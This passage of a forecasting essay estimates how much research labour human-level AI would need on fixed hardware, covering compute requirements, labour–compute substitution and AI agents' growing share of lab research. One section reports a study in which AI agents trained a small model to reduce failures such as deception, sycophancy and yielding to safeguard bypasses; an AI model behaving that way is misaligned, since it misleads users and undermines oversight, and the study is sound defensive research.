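His argument applies to algorithms that researchers have already found. Fixed hardware could also make new ones harder to find, since an algorithm that helps only in very large training runs may look useless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues make this point themselves, and it is similar to Hanson's view that better algorithms follow better hardware.

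Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model along these lines, in which investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress. They conclude that growth in METR's measure of task length must be proportional to growth in computing power. If that is right, progress on fixed hardware eventually stops, and no amount of labour would be enough to reach human-level AI.

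Their main evidence is that task length and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The leading laboratories' staff also grew quickly for much of that time, so a model in which labour drives progress could fit the same data. The evidence for gains that depend on scale justifies lowering *r* for fixed hardware by somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds, but not setting it to zero.

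### Davidson's compute requirement

In his takeoff report, Davidson measures the distance to human-level AI as the training compute needed with 2020 algorithms. He imagines giving experts in 2020 a huge amount of computing power and two to five years to experiment with it, then asks how much training compute they would have needed to produce human-level AI. Because the year is fixed, the requirement excludes later software progress, which a forecaster can add separately without counting it twice.

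Davidson's central figure is 10³⁶ operations. He also works through 10³³ and 10³⁹, and a more optimistic distribution centred on 10³¹. He based these numbers on Cotra's 2020 forecast, but raised her requirements tenfold because she was forecasting AI that transforms the economy, an easier goal than AI that can do every cognitive task. He also cut the probability that training would need more computation than evolution from 10 to 4 percent.

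Much of the uncertainty is about how long a model must work on each example before it can learn from the result. If ten seconds is enough, training takes comparatively little compute. If a model needs a month, as a person might to find out whether a business plan was any good, training takes about 100,000 times as much.

The method assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough without any fundamentally new idea. Davidson notes that letting a trained model think for longer, as reasoning models do, could lower the requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

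The remaining gap is the requirement divided by the effective compute of a present training run:

$$G=\frac{R}{F\times S}$$

Software would have to become *G* = *R*/(*F* × *S*) times more efficient for a training run of 2026 size to produce human-level AI. Here *R* is the number of operations required with 2020 algorithms, *F* is the number of operations in a 2026 training run and *S* is the improvement in software since 2020. If *R* is 10³⁶, *F* is 10²⁶ and software has improved sixfold a year for six years, *G* is about 210,000.

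| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Gap if software improved 2.8-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 195 | 2 | none |
| 10³³ | 20,000 | 210 | 19 |
| 10³⁶ | 20 million | 210,000 | 19,000 |
| 10³⁹ | 20 billion | 210 million | 19 million |

If the largest run of 2026 took 10²⁷ operations, every gap is ten times smaller.

Some combinations of requirement and rate of progress are already hard to believe. With a requirement of 10³¹ and ninefold progress, laboratories should have trained human-level AI by now. At MIRI's highest rate, 60-fold a year, they would already have met even the central requirement of 10³⁶. But MIRI measured that rate only for 2023 to 2025, and extending it over six years or applying it to the frontier would require further evidence.

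Davidson also estimates the gap without relying on the total requirement. He thinks that going from AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take 10⁴ times as much effective compute, with anything from 10 to 10⁸ times plausible. On the central figures above, a 2026 run has an effective compute of about 5 × 10³⁰, a twentieth of the 10³² he associates with a fifth of tasks. If AI can already do a fifth of tasks, the remaining gap would be about 10,000 instead of 210,000.

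### From the gap to researcher-years

The labour calculation needs a gap, a value of *r* and a figure for past labour. The value of *r* and the figure for past labour must describe the same group of people, so the table uses the staff of the leading laboratories for both. It assumes the earlier guess of 10,000 researchers and Ho and Whitfill's continuous growth rate of 0.85 a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
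|---|---|---|
| Improvement needed in software | 10³⁶ / (10²⁶ × 6⁶) | 214,000-fold |
| The same in doublings | log₂ 214,000 | 17.7 |
| Returns to research effort | ln 6 / 0.85 | 2.1 |
| Growth needed in cumulative effort | 2^(17.7/2.1) | about 345-fold |
| Labour so far | 10,000 / 0.85 | 12,000 researcher-years |
| Labour remaining | 12,000 × 344 | 4.1 million researcher-years |

Ten thousand people would need about 400 years to do this work. If their number kept growing 2.3-fold a year, they would finish in about seven years, by which time the laboratories would employ a third of the world's researchers. Repeating the calculation for all 750,000 people in AI research, with their slower growth and correspondingly higher *r*, gives a similar total of 7 million researcher-years.

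The rate of software progress affects this calculation in two ways. A lower rate means that software has improved less since 2020, which widens the gap, and that past labour produced less progress, which lowers *r*. If efficiency has risen threefold a year instead of sixfold, the gap becomes a factor of 14 million and *r* falls to 1.3. The labour remaining rises from 4 million researcher-years to nearly 4 billion.

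The next table varies *r* and the gap separately, keeping past labour at 12,000 researcher-years.

| Gap in software | *r* = 3.5 | *r* = 2.1 | *r* = 1.3 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 5,300 | 9,600 | 24,000 |
| 210 | 44,000 | 140,000 | 730,000 | 26 million |
| 210,000 | 390,000 | 4.1 million | 150 million | 500 billion |
| 210 million | 2.9 million | 110 million | 31 billion | 10¹⁶ |

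The value of *r* matters much less when the gap is small. Going from the highest value to the lowest multiplies the labour needed by eight if software only has to improve twofold, and by more than a million if it has to improve 210,000-fold. A forecaster who believes that human-level AI is far away therefore needs to know *r* much more precisely to give a useful total than one who believes it is close.

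The values of 1.3 and above come from periods when computing power was growing. Ho and Whitfill correct for constant computing power by dividing by three, which lowers an *r* of 2.1 to 0.7. Davidson's hypothetical example, in which gains shrink by a quarter, would lower 2.1 only to 1.6 and put the central total at 26 million researcher-years. Using the ratio from Gundlach and colleagues' smallest training runs would raise the central total to roughly 90 billion researcher-years.

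The meaning of current hardware changes the answer just as much, because it sets the size of the final training run.

| What stays the same | Gap in software | Labour if *r* = 2.1 | Labour if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | 23 | 42,000 | 1.1 million |
| Total stock of chips | 125 | 110,000 | 12 million |
| Largest training run | 210,000 | 4.1 million | 500 billion |

The higher *r* is the better choice if only chip designs are fixed, since researchers would keep getting more chips for their experiments, but the lower *r* is safer if the stock of chips is fixed too. With the lower *r*, the work would take 12 million researcher-years, or a little over a year for all 10 million of the world's researchers, if a single training run can use every AI chip in the United States for a year. If the run can use only a hundredth of those chips, the gap grows to about 12,500 and the labour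 to nearly 9 billion researcher-years, or more than 800 years for the same 10 million people.

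## Whether more research labour can replace more computing power

The labour totals for current hardware are based on the assumption that researchers can run the experiments they need. Researchers test AI ideas mainly by training models and measuring the results, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many of these tests. If a laboratory increases its research staff tenfold without adding chips, each researcher has a tenth as much computing power.

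Extra research labour can make up for part of a shortage of computing power. Researchers with more time for each experiment can design it more carefully, try ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early and write faster code. Sceptics reply that these savings are limited, because a promising idea eventually needs a large-scale test. If they are right, more researcher-years add almost nothing beyond some point.

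### A formula with a ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for a result that depends on two inputs which can partly replace each other:

$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Davidson applies this formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for research and *L* is the amount of research labour. Each is measured relative to today, so all three now equal 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much computing power matters compared with labour, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ) and does not change with the amounts of labour and computing power.

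If ρ is above 0, labour and computing are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes *K* to the power α times *L* to the power 1 − α, the rule behind Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing. If ρ is below 0, the two inputs are complements, and progress has a maximum speed.

When ρ is negative, the term *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, so *Y* approaches its maximum of α^(1/ρ)*K*. If ρ is −0.4, α is 0.5 and *K* stays at 1, this maximum is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold.

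The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour grows and computing does not, with equal weights.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 32,000 | no limit |

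The results differ by less than a factor of three with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 16,000 with 100,000 times the labour. We can therefore learn little about what a much larger workforce could do from records of a field that grew tenfold.

A ceiling also makes the labour needed depend on how quickly people supply it, so a total of researcher-years is misleading unless it comes with a length of time. With the size of the largest training run fixed, the central estimate is about 4 million researcher-years, or 400 years of work for 10,000 people. If ρ is −0.4 and all 10 million of the world's researchers join in, progress becomes only 4.9 times as fast, so the work takes 82 years and uses more than 800 million researcher-years. Even an unlimited number of people would need about 70 years.

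Duplicated work further reduces the maximum speed-up from adding labour. Whitfill and Wu account for it by raising the combined input to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, unlimited labour speeds up progress 2.4-fold instead of 5.7-fold.

### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how laboratories respond to changing prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing and the elasticity is 1, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use twice as much computing per person. With an elasticity of 2.58, it will use about six times as much, and with an elasticity of 0, it will use the same amount as before.

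Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. This gives fewer than thirty observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. They assumed that AI systems did none of the research before 2025. They consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, and leaving out 2024 did not change their overall findings.

Two models give very different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. In the first, research depends on labour and raw computing power, and the elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make the two strong substitutes. In the second, research depends on labour and the number of experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs. If a laboratory doubles both its research computing and the size of its largest run, it can run no more of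 these experiments than before. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results conflict because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing when operations got cheaper, as they would if computing could easily replace people. But their largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment nearly as large rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on something whose relative price is rising suggests that researchers cannot do without it.

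The raw-computing model has somewhat better data but fails a test. If the model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely.

The experiment model has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. Once the model accounts for training compute, only headcount varies on the research side. The near-zero elasticity is therefore very weak evidence that experiments limit progress.

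Even the one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the two estimates, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort both. The other data are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research. For many of the years, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they had to guess which chips each laboratory used.

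The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories randomly vary the labour and computing power given to research teams and compare what the teams achieve. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, the inputs would be complements.

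### The argument over the ceiling

Without a good estimate for AI, people have used one from manufacturing. Epoch AI cited a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that, with an elasticity that low, software improving itself on fixed hardware would stall before it became ten times as efficient.

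Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speeds between about 2 and 100 times today's. He gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI systems could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around an abundant input. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

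The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times. If ρ were −0.4, even an infinite number of ordinary researchers would speed up progress only sixfold. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that people in the field would consider that ceiling low.

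Davidson's most important reply is that the formula holds the wrong thing constant. Researchers need experiments, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest runs matter, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson points out that the world has been able to run a shrinking number of such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

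This reply is strong when the largest training run stays the same size, because the number of full-size experiments would then stop falling. But small experiments may still not be enough to find every important algorithm. Total computing power also grew greatly over the past decade, which may have made up for the shortage of large experiments.

Davidson also thinks a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible and one below thirty times fairly implausible. He bases this on his reasoning about what abundant labour could do and on conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. His best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and he argues that values in this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table shows a threefold difference when labour grows a thousandfold. That difference is small for his purposes, but it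 would turn a ten-year forecast into a thirty-year one.

He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### Whether labour and computing are balanced today

Using equal weights assumes that labour and computing power matter equally at today's levels. But laboratories have increased their computing power faster than their staff, so labour may now be the scarcer input. If the two mattered equally when each researcher had a tenth as much computing power as now, then with a ρ of −0.4, unlimited labour could speed up today's progress 23-fold instead of 5.7-fold.

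Laboratories' budgets, however, suggest a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 percent. In the constant-elasticity formula, the ceiling is then computing's share of research spending raised to the power 1/ρ. With the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill chose for OpenAI, the ceiling is 2.8.

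These adjustments contradict each other, which suggests a problem with the formula. If labour and computing were complements with fixed weights, computing's share of research spending would fall as computing per researcher grew. At the laboratories in Whitfill and Wu's data, the share rose. Either computing can replace labour more easily than the manufacturing estimate implies, or research needs more computing as training runs grow. The sixfold ceiling is a poor basis for a forecast because it follows from a formula that fits neither case.

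If research has needed more computing power only because training runs have grown, keeping the largest run at its current size would stop that need from rising. Extra labour might then achieve more on current hardware than the past decade suggests.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

The supply of human researchers is limited, so a thousandfold increase in labour would have to come from AI systems. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could run on tasks that AI can already do. It started with the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, out of about 1.1 million. It then used the chips' speed, the computation each token takes and figures on ChatGPT use to arrive at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

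Epoch AI then converted tokens into working days in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day contains about 240,000 tokens of thought and the chips could run 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, the chips could run 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The later estimate of 20 million researchers for OpenAI's chips falls well within this range.

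The number of AI workers also depends on whether each one needs as much computation as a brain. If it does, and a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers.

If the stock of chips is fixed, these workers compete with experiments and customers for hardware. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and 600,000 chips, all used for experiments. It then moves some of the chips to running AI researchers, each as good as a person at every task. Each chip runs 15 of them, as Epoch AI's central figures imply. The next table compares two rules for the pace of progress. The first is a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, described in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). In this model, the pace is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. The second is the constant-elasticity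 formula with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights.

| Chips moved to AI researchers | AI researchers | Speed-up, Greenblatt's model | Speed-up, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 900,000 | 40 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 4.5 million | 75 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 8.1 million | 50 | 0.6 |

Under both rules, the laboratory gets most of the possible speed-up while keeping most of its experiments. If the inputs are complements, moving half the chips from experiments to running AI researchers results in slower progress than moving 1% of them, and moving 90% makes progress slower than it was with 1,000 people and no AI researchers. A laboratory's useful research labour is therefore much smaller than the number of AI copies its chips could run if they did nothing else.

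OpenAI's experience in August suggests that laboratories are short of computing power for research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), security restrictions cut the number of chips it used for one type of training on its newest class of models by 59 percent in a week. Training of other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

A shortage of human labour can also limit how much research AI copies produce. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, people have to do the tasks that AI cannot, and research needs every kind of task. With his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do nine-tenths. The model leaves out the computing that experiments use, so these ceilings would apply even if experiments needed none.

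He simulated the model with many combinations of plausible inputs. In 49 percent of them, AI progress kept accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and a fixed human staff. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower that share. Cunningham and colleagues separately calculated that progress would keep accelerating by itself only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated that the gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though they think it is rising.

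### Why headcount no longer measures effort

Headcounts don't include the work of AI systems, which has grown quickly. Before June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. If an agent's hour counted the same as a person's, research labour per employee would have more than doubled in under three months.

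An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Even so, by mid-August the median researcher was using more than 600 dollars' worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about 150,000 dollars over a 250-day working year.

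Anthropic measures AI's contribution as a share of work rather than in hours. Its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August and took part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Infobae also reports that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's internal platform. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so that is nearly six agents per employee, counting those who do no research.

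These figures measure how much work AI does, which may differ from how much it speeds up progress. The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

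Tadepalli argues that METR overstates AI's role when it attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. A laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and after accounting for that computing, he puts AI's share below half. By Greenblatt's formula, a fivefold increase in research computing doubles the pace of progress with no change in labour. Anthropic's spending on research computing rose about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. Computing was already growing before then, so it cannot explain the whole acceleration, but it could explain a large part.

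Employees' estimates are much higher than the measured effect. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. On Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold increase in everyone's labour would make progress about four times as fast, even with no extra computing power. The employees may be overestimating, or their extra work may go into tasks that do little to speed up research. Ideas may also be getting harder to find.

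METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. This is useful evidence about a company whose computing power is growing quickly, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if that growth stopped.

### Which research tasks AI does well

AI labour replaces computing power only if it gets more out of each experiment. AI systems are now good at running many experiments that need little computing power and can be scored automatically, but they are still poor at judging which experiments that need a lot of it are worth running.

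The clearest success with experiments that need little computing power comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Each team of five AI agents had to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in a small open model. These included deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards, and existing tests could measure each one. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

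The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each of those seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

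The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The agents' work cost about 4 dollars an hour, compared with 150 for a researcher.

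Training with all 1,601 of the agents' methods took only about 800 hours on a single chip, or a little over a month. A shortage of chips would hardly slow down this kind of research, so extra labour could achieve a lot. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and that studying them would take many long runs. In an early trial on a much larger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent tested just over 50 solutions in 60 hours. Its best solution scored 65 percent on a safety test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

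Choosing the right experiment matters more when each one is expensive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers rated proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters were confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, and most models did little better than chance. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time.

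With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody ran the proposals to see which ones worked. If the researchers' preferences are right and a laboratory can run only one proposal from each pair, choosing correctly 77 percent of the time instead of 60 percent would give it 28 percent more good projects for the same computing power.

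*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found similar weakness in decisions made during a project. It tested 14 models on choices between directions in research and engineering. They averaged 51 percent on both kinds of research choice, about the same as guessing. On engineering choices, they averaged 58 percent on one kind and 36 percent on another, which required noticing a mistake before the agent doing the work did.

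Models this weak at choosing research directions can still replace a lot of human labour in writing code, running tests and repeating small experiments. But if they pick large experiments almost at random, a million copies will use up the computing power without learning much more from each run.
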